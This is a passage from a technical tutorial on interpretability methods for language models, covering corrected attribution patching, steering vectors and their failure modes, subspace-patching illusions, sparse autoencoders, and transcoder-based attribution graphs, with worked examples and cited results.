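Zhang and Wang avoid this by computing one Hessian product for all components at once, which took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on Pythia-410M. But each component's share of that product also includes its interactions with the other patches. Suppose M = a₁a₂ and both activations go from 1 to 2. Patching a₁ alone raises M by 1, which matches the gradient estimate. The joint product would add 0.5 to that estimate because it also accounts for the change in a₂.

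These interactions can be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares them with each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B. The typical ratio of interaction to curvature rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77 among all 1,152. A batched correction should therefore be checked against exact patches before relying on it.

### Correcting with a few exact measurements

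Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, doesn't use second derivatives. It relies on the observation that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign. For a layer of neurons it works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching and sort the neurons by the size of their estimates.
2. Divide them into eight equal groups and patch 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group.
3. Take the median error of these 64 and add it to every estimate you don't measure.
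4. Spend the remaining 192 exact patches on the largest estimates.

The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

They compared several methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, and the times are seconds per layer:

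| Method | Error, indirect object | Time | Error, factual | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
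| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Batching may explain part of the difference, since a separate cost calculation used timings from exact patches run in batches of 16 and Hessian products run one at a time. Even so, it's hard to see a reason to use multi-step corrections for neurons.

In the main tests, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. It adds little if you only need a shortlist of the most important components. On Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is more useful if you need accurate values for thousands of components.

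A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. For attention heads on factual completion, it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection bias, since they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large. Adding a learned correction reduces the error only if the correction has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Where the method helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements had used.

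### Screen, flag, correct and confirm

Exact patching may be fast enough that you don't need an approximation. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so patching each one exactly takes 144 forward passes per prompt pair. The approximation is worthwhile for neurons, dictionary features and individual token positions, or for many prompts.

1. **Set up the comparison.** Choose prompt pairs that differ only in the property of interest and line up token by token. Use a difference between output scores for M, and avoid any measure with a minimum at the unpatched run. Patch neurons after their activation function.
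2. **Screen.** Run attribution patching on every component, recomputing the attention weights for queries and keys. When you average over prompts, average the absolute values as well as the signed ones, so that opposite effects don't hide a component.
3. **Flag.** In a smooth network, compute the reliability score and set the threshold using a small random sample of exact patches. In a ReLU network, compare the gradients at several points along the path instead. Add some components with near-zero estimates to the flagged set, since both saturation and closed gates produce them.
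4. **Correct.** Patch the flagged components exactly if you can afford to. If there are too many, measure a representative sample and shift the other estimates by its median error. Hold back a few exact measurements to check that the shift helps.
5. **Confirm.** Patch every finalist exactly on prompts you didn't use for screening, and report those values instead of the estimates. Then patch the finalists together, because their joint effect may differ from the sum. For a finalist whose estimate was badly wrong, an amplitude sweep shows where along the path the response bends.
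6. **Estimate what you missed.** Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect that the screening could have missed, provided that effects roughly add up. If that limit is close to the effect of your weakest finalist, the shortlist isn't complete, and you need to screen again with more exact patches.

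## Steering a model by adding a direction

Activation patching makes a different change for each pair of inputs, but steering adds the same vector v to the activation a on every input, with a strength λ that you choose:

a′ = a + λv.

Steering adds a vector v to a layer's activations, and the later layers then run as usual. People use it to make models more truthful or less toxic without retraining them, and cite its success as evidence that a model represents a concept along v. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but it can still shift the model's output the wrong way on a large share of inputs. Even where it works, the vector may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

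### Making the vector

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. Braun builds one for short-sightedness from questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Each question goes through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer and once by the letter of the patient one. You record both activations at that letter, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over all questions. Adding this vector with λ = 1 moves the mean of the patient activations exactly onto the mean of the short-sighted ones, so 1 is a natural unit of strength, although individual activations can still end up in the wrong place.

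You can also add a probe's weight vector, although this can change other features too, as it did in the XOR network. Another option is to add a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Lee and colleagues cite an example in which researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge.

Most people add the vector to the residual stream after a middle layer, either at the last token or at every token after the prompt. Braun, citing earlier work, reports that a vector loses much of its effect when added far from the layer it came from.

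All of this assumes that the concept has one direction, that the direction is right for every input, and that the effect grows with λ. The XOR network breaks the last two assumptions. Starting from (0.6, 0.2), add k·(1, 1) to the input:

| k | Sum s | Output | Prediction from the initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
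| 1 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The output rises until the second gate opens at k = 0.1, then falls back to its original value at k = 0.2. At (0.9, 0.6), where that gate is already open, adding the same vector lowers the output immediately. With k = 0.1, the output rises by 0.2 for the first input and falls by 0.2 for the second, so the average effect is zero even though the vector strongly affects both outputs.

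### How often steering goes wrong

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, they made difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the steerability.

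For every behaviour, some inputs had negative slopes, meaning that the vector moved them the wrong way. For several behaviours, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, which is hardly better than the share of about half expected from a vector with no consistent effect.

The answer format is part of the explanation. A vector that only makes "Yes" more likely works when "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour and backfires when "No" is, which produces two clusters of inputs with opposite slopes. Tan and colleagues found two clusters for some behaviours, and the answer's letter or wording often explained much of the variation. They had balanced the answers in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't prevent this.

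Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions mostly remained easy to steer with them (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average. They consider this a harder test of linear representation than success on familiar prompts, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range.

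Braun repeated the experiment on 36 of the behaviours with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training questions and 500 test questions for each. With λ = 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Both studies used older chat models and scored a single answer token, so the shares may differ for newer models or longer answers.

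### What predicts unreliable steering

Braun looked for warning signs in the training activations. One is low directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences that were averaged to make it. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement and moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

You can see the same thing in the steering vector's length, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out in the average. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour have about the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

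The other sign is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun found that other linear directions separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun fitted and tested those directions on the same 1,000 activations, and a linear probe of this size can fit almost any labels on so few activations.

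Changing the training prompts to increase agreement doesn't make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, and adding instructions or worked examples raised the agreement considerably. But none of the seven was clearly better at steering, and between 29% and 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. Instructions probably raise the agreement because every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format.

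The seven vectors for a behaviour also pointed in quite different directions, and the average cosine between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If almost orthogonal vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well, success with one of them is poor evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the behaviour.

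### Telling three causes apart

A concept may have no single direction. The days of the week are an extreme case. In some models they lie on a circle, so moving each day to the next takes a different vector. The seven vectors add up to zero because they lead once around the circle and back to the start, so a difference of means for "one day later" would also be zero.

Alternatively, the concept may have a usable direction on every input, but that direction may differ between inputs. In the XOR network, for example, the direction (1, 1) raises the output at (0.6, 0.2) but lowers it at (0.9, 0.6).

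The third possibility is that the direction is right but the output doesn't change linearly with the strength λ. It may stay flat until λ is large, or rise and then fall. Braun found that the training differences within a behaviour varied little in length, and concluded that the main problem was disagreement in their directions, not the choice of strength. But Braun compared only the activations, which doesn't show how the later layers respond to a step of that length.

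Any of these causes can move the output the wrong way at λ = 1 or make the fitted slope negative. If you apply the seven strengths used by Tan and colleagues to the XOR network at (0.6, 0.2), the fitted slope is −0.49, although the true slope at zero is +2. By their measure, this input would count as impossible to steer in the intended direction, but the fitted slope is negative only because the strengths are too large.

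The gradient helps tell these cases apart. If M is the output measure, ∇M(a)·v is the slope of the response at λ = 0 for one input.

| Cause | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No single direction | The training differences form a curve or several groups, and their average is short | One vector per group, or a rotation within the plane |
| The direction differs between inputs | ∇M(a)·v is clearly negative for some inputs | Separate vectors for different kinds of input, or an affine map of the activation instead of a constant shift |
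| The response is nonlinear in strength | ∇M(a)·v is positive or near zero, but the effect jumps, levels off or reverses as λ grows | Another strength, if possible chosen for each input |

### When a direction works but the model doesn't use it

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The input changes only the first, and the later layers depend only on the second, so the model passes no information about the input through this activation. Adding (0, 1) still changes the output, because it moves the second coordinate to a value that no input produces.

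Subspace patching can fail in the same way, even though it takes the size of the change from real inputs. You run the model on two inputs and copy only the part of the activation along a unit vector d from one run to the other. If Δ is the difference between the two activations, the patch adds (d·Δ)d. If Δ is (1, 0) and d points halfway between the two axes, the patch adds (0.5, 0.5), which raises the output by 0.5 through the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation adds (1, 0), which has no effect on the output.

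*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. The patched model behaves as if the feature had changed, although the feature normally affects the output through another pathway or not at all. Makelov and colleagues want further evidence that a subspace is faithful to the model's computation, but they don't reject subspace patching.

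Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation should do. A dormant route is a real finding about what a model could compute after an intervention, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the model computes its answer on ordinary inputs.

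Comparing the patch's effect with that of copying the whole activation catches some of these cases. On the indirect object identification task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in a neuron layer that lowered the difference between the two answers' scores by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole output raised it by 8%. The comparison can also miss an illusion. In their three-dimensional toy model, Δ is (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the third coordinate carries the real effect. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves that coordinate unchanged, yet has exactly the same effect on the output as copying the whole activation.

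### Why learned directions can beat the whole activation

Some methods learn the direction by training it to change the output. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts d until replacing one prompt's activation along d with another prompt's makes the model give the second prompt's answer. Patching along such a direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

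*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Let w be the gradient of the output measure and Δ the change made by patching the whole activation. A patch along a unit direction d then has an effect of about (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the approximate effect of the whole patch, so one direction can exceed the total only if the others together have a negative effect. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation gives 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.21, because it leaves out the orthogonal direction, which has an effect of −0.21.

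If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output scores on tasks with two possible answers, so the best direction there should have about 3.3 times the whole activation's effect. They trained directions at this site in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, the median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole activation. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole activation's effect on each pair of prompts, the trained direction's effect differed from it by a median of 3%.

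They then trained directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to about a billion parameters. At 16,489 combinations, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. At 4,300 combinations, the direction changed the output, but copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the entire prompt.

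Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Let a be the gradient of an attention score with respect to the patched activation. Copying the whole activation changes the score by about a·Δ, while patching along a learned direction d changes it by about (a·d)(d·Δ). As before, a direction between a and Δ can raise the score even when a·Δ is zero. If the attention weight starts at 1%, the score has to rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach 50%. Patching along a learned direction may raise the score that much even when copying the whole activation barely changes the weight.

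To measure this route, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. This removed 58% of the total excess but kept 90% of the total effect of copying whole activations. In one example, the input to Qwen2.5-0.5B was a movie review containing the word "cherished". At layer 10, copying the whole activation at that word gave 9% of the effect of switching the reviews, while the learned direction gave 86%. With the attention weights held, the learned direction gave 9%.

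These experiments copied parts of activations rather than adding steering vectors. Differences of means had 0.88 times the total effect of the whole activation, so they showed no overall inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a study of refusal in which freezing attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. The results are therefore a concern mainly for directions trained to change the output, which include some steering vectors. For a difference of means, the strength λ is the bigger concern, because a large enough value can push any vector past what real inputs produce.

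### A steering test

1. **Make the vector.** Use about 150 to 250 pairs and balance the answer formats. In Braun's data, vectors from 150 pairs mostly had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500, though the 500 included the 150. Choose the layer on validation questions and keep the test questions separate.
2. **Check the training differences.** Compute their cosines with the vector and plot them in a few dimensions, to see whether they form groups or a curve.
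3. **Plot a dose-response curve for every test input.** Run the amplitude sweep described earlier along v, with strengths up to at least 1.5 in both directions, and use ∇M(a)·v to help tell the causes of failure apart.
4. **Run controls of the same length.** Use random vectors, and also swap the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs, recompute the difference of means and rescale it to the length of v. The second control plays the same role as the random-difference baseline described earlier.
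5. **Report the share of inputs that move the wrong way.** Give it for each strength, next to the mean effect and the share for the controls, and split it by answer letter and wording. A mean effect of 1 could come from every input rising by 1, or from two thirds rising by 2 and one third falling by 1.
6. **Measure side effects.** Test fluency, general ability and some unrelated behaviours at the strength you plan to use. Braun reports earlier findings that strengths of 1 and −1 cost a few percentage points on a broad knowledge test, while large strengths made open-ended text worse.
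7. **Test whether the model uses the route.** Copy the whole activation between contrasting prompts at the same layer and token, then patch only the part along v. If the part has a much larger effect, or the whole activation has none, don't count the steering result as evidence of how the model normally works. Repeat both patches with attention frozen to find out whether the effect depends on changed attention weights. Because an illusory direction can match the whole activation exactly, also check that ordinary inputs change the activation along the component of v that the later layers read.

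## Decomposing activations with sparse dictionaries and tracing circuits through them

To steer a model, you choose a concept and then look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without a list of concepts, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers also trace how such directions affect one another on a given prompt and call the resulting map of the computation an attribution graph. Both methods leave out part of what the model does, but you can measure some of what is missing.

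### One affine map, a threshold and a sum

For an activation x, an SAE computes

c = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·c + b_dec

The encoder is an affine map followed by a threshold function σ. Each entry of c is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The decoder sums these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. A dictionary feature is a unit of the SAE, and the network itself may or may not use it.

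Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few features active. Older SAEs use ReLU for σ and add a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which also makes the strengths too small. For example, if x is a single direction of length 1, minimising (1 − c)² + 0.2c over the strength c gives 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

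For a fixed set of active features, the reconstruction x̂ is an affine function of x, so an SAE is piecewise linear. Neighbouring pieces meet at their boundary in a ReLU SAE, but the reconstruction can jump there with TopK or JumpReLU. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5 goes straight from 0 to 0.5. Two almost identical activations can have different active features if they lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

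### What a single encoding step can't recover

Suppose the dictionary contains the two directions from the probing example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both features are active at strength 1. The activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, their dot products with the activation are both 1.6, and decoding them gives (2.56, 1.28), which is 1.6 times too long. Solving c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8) instead recovers the correct strengths. The second coordinate requires 0.8c₂ = 0.8, so c₂ is 1, and the first then makes c₁ equal to 1.

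An SAE can avoid this problem because it learns encoder weights separately from the dictionary. As in the probing example, the weights (1, −0.75) give the first feature's strength exactly, and (0, 1.25) give the second's. Exact recovery works here only because there are no more features than dimensions.

The directions u = (1, 0), v = (−0.5, 0.87) and w = (−0.5, −0.87) lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with non-negative strengths, in exactly one way, so every point has a correct code. But no encoder of the form above can compute that code for every point. The unit for u has to give 1 for u alone and 1 for u + v, so adding v must not change its output, and the same holds for w. The unit's weights would therefore have to be orthogonal to both v and w, and in a plane only the zero vector is. With zero weights, the unit gives the same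 output for every point, whatever its bias or jump threshold.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity can't recover every code, even when the codes are recoverable in principle. An SAE's encoder is called amortised because it learns one quick rule for all activations, while sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes.

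Adding a hidden layer to the encoder can close the gap in the example, because the strength of u is exactly ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3) and a hidden layer can compute |x₂|. O'Neill and colleagues tested such encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered strengths. When they trained the encoders on the true strengths, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, the hidden layer improved the recovered strengths only slightly, and sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods.

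They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features each on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. To measure how readable the features were, they had GPT-4o explain 500 features per method. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. They scored these predictions by F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Features that never activate | Median F1 |
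|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer improved both the reconstruction and the explanations. But the result comes from one layer of one small model, and O'Neill and colleagues say they can't yet explain the higher F1 score. They also call their sparse coding badly tuned.

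A more powerful encoder may also find features that the network can't read, because the encoder could compute them itself, as the nonlinear probe did when it rebuilt XOR from its inputs. O'Neill and colleagues consider this objection too restrictive, since activations already result from many layers of computation. Their F1 scores don't show that the network uses these features, because a feature can be easy to explain without affecting the output.

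The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is on real activations. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results in which a single encoding step recovers most codes with high probability if the codes follow a suitable distribution and the weights start close to the right dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accepts the theorem and defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. According to the paper, the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the optimal codes.

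### What reconstruction errors contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error x − x̂ of SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations. On 97,000 others, this map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

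A linear map can predict the error well if the dictionary lacks some features. If an activation is (z₁, z₂) and the dictionary contains only (1, 0), the error is (0, z₂), which is a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues also checked that the map wasn't mainly undoing shrinkage.

The amortisation gap produces an error that no linear map can predict. With the three directions above as encoder weights, the SAE reconstructs u and v perfectly when each is active alone. When both are active, it gives each a strength of 0.5 and returns half of u + v. The error is therefore zero at u and at v but nonzero at u + v, which is impossible for a linear map.

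Engels and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active features in the middle layers, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well, and their features were harder to interpret. This suggests that a larger dictionary would reduce the linear error by adding missing features, but the nonlinear error would remain.

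The amortisation gap seems to explain only a small part of the error in these models. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but searched for better codes for each activation instead of using the encoder's, the nonlinear error fell only slightly. Predicting the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. A better search, or a dictionary trained together with one, might change this conclusion.

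Engels and colleagues put each part into the forward pass and found that it increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also found that large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so even when the average error is low, there may be particular texts that no available dictionary describes well.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harms predictions about as much as moving it the same distance towards another real activation. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that the replacement did more harm than an equally large move in a random direction. In two follow-ups, other researchers instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, and the excess harm disappeared, so a random direction was too weak a baseline.

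### Why a list of active features isn't enough

If an activation were just a sum of independent features, you could build a realistic one by picking features at random. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards various targets in equal steps, and recorded the step at which the final layer's response rose fastest.

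| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Sum of features matched for how often they are active and for their similarity to the strongest feature | 43.5 |
| Sum of features matched only for how often they are active | 49.6 |
| Random point with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 |

Matching the angles between features made the artificial activations behave much more like real ones, but some of the difference between the two artificial kinds arose because those without matched angles lay further from the starting point. In a second test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved away from each kind of activation instead of towards it. Real activations had a clearer plateau around them than any of the artificial ones, and reconstruction error explained little of this difference.

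The model's response therefore depends on which features occur together and on the angles between them. If you switch features on in arbitrary combinations, you may be testing the model on activations that it never produces.

A model's response to a single dictionary feature isn't linear in the feature's strength either. Giglemiani and colleagues cite Lindsey's finding that removing a feature changed a model's performance much more than doubling the feature did. If the response were linear, the two changes would have equal and opposite effects.

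### How an SAE splits a circle

Curved features such as the days of the week need more than one direction, and an SAE may use many more than necessary. On a circle of radius 1, four dictionary directions along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct every point exactly, with strengths |cos θ| and |sin θ| that sum to 1.27 on average. With 32 evenly spaced directions, the two nearest ones can also reconstruct each point exactly, and their strengths sum to at most 1.005. A penalty on total strength therefore favours 32 directions over four.

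A strict limit on the number of active features has a similar effect. If only one may be active at a time, you need 32 directions to keep the error below 10% everywhere on the circle.

Each of these features would respond to a short arc, and the list of labels would not reveal the circle even if every label were accurate. To find the circle, you can group dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and plot real activations in the space that each group spans. Researchers used this method to find the circles of days and months described earlier. Lee and colleagues list another candidate for this check, a spiral that represents the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

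Even without curved features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations may differ. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, reaching 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem when the computing budget is small. A flat loss curve is therefore not enough reason to stop training or to conclude that the network itself contains each direction.

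### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computes it. Much of a transformer's computation happens in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons. To trace one SAE feature's effect on another through an MLP, you have to linearise all the neurons on the way.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

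aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ·xˡ)
ŷˡ = the sum over all layers k ≤ l of W_decᵏ→ˡ·aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷˡ approximates the MLP's output.

They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with its transcoder. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted wrongly or easily.

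Half is too few to explain individual outputs, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly:

1. Run the prompt through the original model, and record the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the active transcoder features.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error vector, which is whatever the reconstruction missed.
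3. Hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and error vectors at their recorded values.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error vector on every later feature and on the output scores.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The features' thresholds are the only remaining nonlinearities. The exact match isn't evidence that the transcoder is right, because the error vectors would guarantee a match even if the transcoder's weights were random.

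Training a transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9B model. They say that separate transcoders for each layer, or even the original neurons, can also give useful graphs. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets you test the graphs by changing feature strengths.

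### One edge, step by step

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ · (the sum over layers l of eₜᵀ·Jₗ·dₛ,ₗ)

where aₛ is the strength of s, dₛ,ₗ is the vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. Jₗ is the frozen linear map from layer l to the layer where t reads. It includes paths through attention and the residual stream, but none through the MLPs, since transcoder features have replaced those.

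Suppose s has a strength of 2 and writes (1, 0) at one layer, and t reads at the same token with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Two paths connect them:

- Through the residual stream, (1, 0) arrives unchanged. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.
- Through one attention head, normalisation divides the vector by 2, the head's matrices swap its coordinates, and the attention weight multiplies it by 0.5. The result is (0, 0.25), and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.2.

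The total is 0.8, so the edge is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If all the other edges into t add up to 0.4, the input to t is 2. With a threshold of 1, t is active at strength 2.

If you halve s while everything else stays frozen, its edge falls to 0.8 and the strength of t falls to 1.2, as the graph predicts. If you remove s, the input to t falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the strength of t drops by 2 instead of 1.6. The edge is an exact share of the target's input on this prompt, but the effect of removing the source also depends on whether a gate switches.

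### What the graph of an addition shows

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer, which combine to give 95. Intermediate features respond to particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs these intermediate features. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is an affine function of the inputs it receives from the two numbers. This function's values for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4, the same constraint that stopped an affine map from computing XOR. If the values for 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, then at least one of the values for 1+3 and 2+4 must exceed it too, so no single step can detect "the sum is 5".

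Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same pattern would give 92. These interventions are better evidence that there are two separate paths than for any exact account of how the digits change.

### What freezing hides

A graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the interesting step, where attention selects "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature marking the text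 after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A graph also leaves out features that are inactive because others suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that promote "can't answer" responses. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, you need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but those features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented name, "Michael Batkin".

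Extending the graphs to attention is harder because an attention score is a product of two input-dependent vectors. Suppose the token that is attending has features with strengths aᵢ and directions dᵢ, and the token it may attend to has strengths bⱼ and directions fⱼ. With normalisation frozen, the score is

the sum over all pairs i, j of aᵢbⱼ·(dᵢᵀMfⱼ)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. You can therefore attribute the score exactly to pairs of features, apart from any reconstruction error. But with 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs for every head and pair of tokens. The formula also stops at the score, and the softmax still has to turn scores into weights. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this approach as future work, along with learning sparse replacements for the attention layers themselves. They warn that several heads may share one behaviour, in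 which case studying each head separately could mislead.

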